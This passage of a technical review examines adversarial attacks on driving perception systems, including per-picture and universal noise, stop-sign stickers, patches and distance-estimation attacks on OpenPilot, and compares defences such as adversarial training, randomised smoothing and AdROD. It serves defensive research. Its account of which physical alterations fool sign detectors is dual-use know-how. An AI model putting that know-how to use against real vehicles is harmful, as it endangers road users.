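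However, these tests used "universal" noise, a single pattern applied to every picture, which is a much weaker attack than noise computed for each picture. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed noise for each picture in one video sequence at 5/255, the adversarially trained detector found nothing. The gains in the table therefore apply only to universal noise, and the gain against ordinary per-picture PGD could be close to zero. The researchers consider universal attacks more feasible in real life, which is reasonable because an attacker can't easily compute new noise for every frame a passing car records.

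They also tried single-step training with a random start on the two-class nuScenes detector. The resulting detector scored 0.2% at 5/255, below the standard detector's 0.7%, which they attributed to catastrophic overfitting. Choi and Tian's single-step training at 4/255 didn't collapse, so this failure isn't inevitable for detectors.

### Why a pixel budget says little about stickers and light

An l-infinity budget describes a sticker poorly, because a sticker can change a few pixels completely but leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a 7 × 7 square covers about 5% of a 32 × 32 picture. If a sticker of that size changes every colour value in the square by half the full range, its l-infinity size is about 128/255, and a budget that large would allow the entire picture to be turned grey. The sticker's l2 size is √147 × 0.5, or about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a change of 8/255 to every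 value in the picture.

Lighting changes, by contrast, can exceed the pixel budget and still be harmless. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 20 levels, the change is 20/255, more than twice the usual budget, but a driver can still read the sign easily. A pixel budget therefore excludes some harmless changes as well as many harmful ones.

The natural measure of a sticker's size is the share of the object it covers, but its effect also depends on the object's distance from the camera. An object of width W at distance d is about fW/d pixels wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a sign 75 cm wide is 75 pixels wide at 10 metres and 15 at 50 metres. A sticker over 5% of the sign therefore covers about 280 pixels at 10 metres and 11 at 50 metres.

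Wu and colleagues measured how well training against pixel budgets protects signs from such alterations. They simulated two physical attacks on digital pictures:

- For stickers on stop signs, the attacker could alter a fixed set of small rectangles on each of 40 pictures.
- For patches, the attacker designed one square to push any sign towards a chosen class, then placed it at random on the pictures.

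They also proposed adversarial training that uses altered rectangles instead of faint noise. For each training picture, the method searches for the position where a plain grey rectangle raises the loss most, then runs PGD only inside that rectangle. The table compares the standard network with one that had pixel-budget training at 16/255 and one that had a faster version of rectangle training, which uses the gradient to narrow down the positions.

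| Test | Standard | Pixel-budget training | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, no attack | 98.7% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 25.0% | 42.5% | 84.0% |
| Patch over 5% of the picture | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Patch over 15% | 40.7% | 66.1% | 81.8% |
| Patch over 25% | 22.5% | 40.8% | 58.7% |

Pixel-budget training gained 62 points against noise at 8/255 but only 17.5 points against stickers, while rectangle training gained 59 points against the same stickers. There were only 40 stop signs, so each counts for 2.5 points, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be due to chance. Adversarial training can therefore protect signs against stickers if the training attack resembles them.

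The gain from rectangle training rises and then falls as the patch gets larger, much as the gain for pixel budgets does as ε increases. It was 15 points for a patch covering 5% of the picture, 30 at 10%, 41 at 15%, 39 at 20% and 36 at 25%. The patch attack was fairly weak, because it used the same patch for every picture and didn't choose the best position.

Training against faint noise can make a network more vulnerable to patches. On the face pictures, it lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 48.3% against a patch covering 5% of the picture. Results were similarly mixed for the detectors in Pavlitskaya and colleagues' study, where the patch covered about 1% of the scene.

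| Dataset and classes | Standard, with patch | Gain from training on noise at 5/255 | Gain from training on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 13.6% | 29.2 points | 38.6 points |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 4.4% | 23.5 points | 39.8 points |
| nuScenes, cars | 6.2% | −2.7 points | 55.7 points |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 1.0% | 11.9 points | 17.0 points |

Training on patches worked better against patches in all four cases, but it didn't reliably protect against noise. On KITTI, it lowered the car detector's score under noise at 5/255 from 34.7% to 24.5%. A car maker therefore can't assume that training against one kind of attack protects against the other.

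Randomised smoothing, another defence, did better than pixel-budget training against the stop-sign stickers, with 62.5% accuracy. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey, give the guarantee that comes with it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and no other answer has a probability above p_B, then no change smaller than

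$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in l2 size can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the guaranteed size is about 0.58, roughly a tenth of the l2 size of the example sticker. The guarantee thus says nothing about a sticker of that size, even though smoothing helped in practice.

### Tests on driving systems in 2025 and 2026

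*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on YOLOv8 and OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. OpenPilot estimates the distance to the car ahead, so its errors are measured in metres rather than counted as misclassifications. The strongest attack made cars within 20 metres appear 34 metres farther away on average, which could cause the system to hit them.

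Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's network on a mixture of four attacks, and the average error within 20 metres fell to 5.8 metres. But when the images contained random noise, the retrained network placed cars at 60 to 80 metres an average of 43 metres too close. They concluded that adversarial training had improved short-range estimates but worsened long-range ones. Their results under the three deliberate attacks don't clearly show this, since the same network's average error at 60 to 80 metres was at most 1.5 metres. The 43-metre error may be specific to random noise, or a handful of frames may have caused it.

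YOLOv8 had to detect only one class, stop signs. Training on the mixture raised its mAP from 70.5% to 90.6% under random noise and from 72.7% to 88.6% under FGSM. The same training lowered mAP from 95.1% to 87.9% under Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and from 89.0% to 82.0% under a simulated sticker attack. Training on the sticker examples alone lowered mAP under FGSM to 40.8%.

These gains are hard to interpret. Auto-PGD is normally much stronger than random noise, but here it harmed the standard detector far less. Chen and colleagues don't state the perturbation budgets, so the attacks may have differed in size. They also appear to have tested the retrained networks on images made to fool the original ones. Attacks designed against the retrained networks would probably have done more damage.

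Road tests add conditions that per-image scores leave out. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) examines whether a car recognises a stop sign consistently while there is still enough distance to react safely. The system's confidence was erratic when the sign was altered, and when severe sun glare was added, it still failed to give reliable results within the safety margin. A detector could therefore recognise the sign in many individual frames and still leave the car too little time to stop.

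Another recent defence avoids adversarial training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, argue that adversarially trained detectors adapt too closely to the attacks used in training. Their system instead generates new detectors from random numbers for each video frame, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones a car will use. It starts with an ordinary detector and changes the weights Θ of a layer to

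$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA,$$

where B and A are two thin matrices that a second network produces from the random numbers. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, matrices of width four need only 4,096 values instead of 262,144. The system also alters the input picture differently for each detector, because changing the weights alone left the detectors vulnerable to some of the same patches.

The researchers report that AdROD did better than five other defences and generalised better than the adversarially trained detectors they tested. They assume a strong attacker who knows everything about the system except the random numbers, and who can place patterns in the scene but can't change every pixel of the camera's picture. That is realistic for a car, but it means their results can't show how AdROD would perform against an 8/255 attack.

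Running many detectors is also slow. On a small onboard computer, a single YOLO detector processed 66.9 frames per second and an ensemble of ten processed 5.4. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 20 centimetres between frames with the single detector and 2.6 metres with the ensemble. A second version of AdROD therefore runs the ensemble only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears.

Researchers in the wider field have not agreed on a defence or a common test. Gupta and Passerone conclude that vision systems using cameras and laser scanners remain vulnerable to attacks that are increasingly hard to notice. Their examples include shadows, light that only a camera registers, and reflective patches activated by a car's headlights. They propose shared datasets, measures and test procedures for future work. Without these, gains reported for different driving systems can't be ranked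 against each other.

### Which findings carry over?

None of the driving experiments directly compares fine and coarse labels on the same road objects over a range of perturbation sizes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues come closest, but their one-class and two-class scores measure different things. The findings on general images can still suggest what to expect for road objects, though some apply more safely than others.

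- The rise and fall of the gain with the test budget carries over to signs. The position of the peak doesn't, so it has to be measured for each network.
- Similarity probably matters more than the number of classes. Adversarial training should protect the difference between a stop sign and a yield sign better than the difference between two speed limits, though the LISA averages can't confirm this.
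- The warnings about weak attacks and single-step training apply to detectors as well.
- A gain against a pixel budget doesn't carry over to patches, and a gain in classification doesn't show that a detector will find the object in the first place.

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that the absolute gain from adversarial training was 24 points larger for coarse labels than for fine ones, but this result may not carry over to signs. When the same network supplies both the coarse and fine scores, the coarse gain can exceed the fine gain by at most the share of pictures that the adversarially trained network gets wrong at the fine level. For the LISA network trained at 16/255, that share is 7.5% at a test budget of 4/255 and 13.2% at 8/255, if the measured accuracies are correct.

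At 4/255, the gain could even be larger for fine classes than for coarse ones. The standard sign network misclassified 38% of the pictures at that perturbation size, and many of those mistakes may have been between similar signs, such as two speed limits.

Traffic signs are good for testing this because the standard network keeps useful accuracy at perturbation sizes where standard CIFAR networks have almost none. Researchers could group the 16 LISA signs by what they require of the driver, then run fine and coarse attacks on the standard and adversarially trained networks at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. Repeating the test with stickers of increasing area would show whether the same pattern holds for physical attacks.
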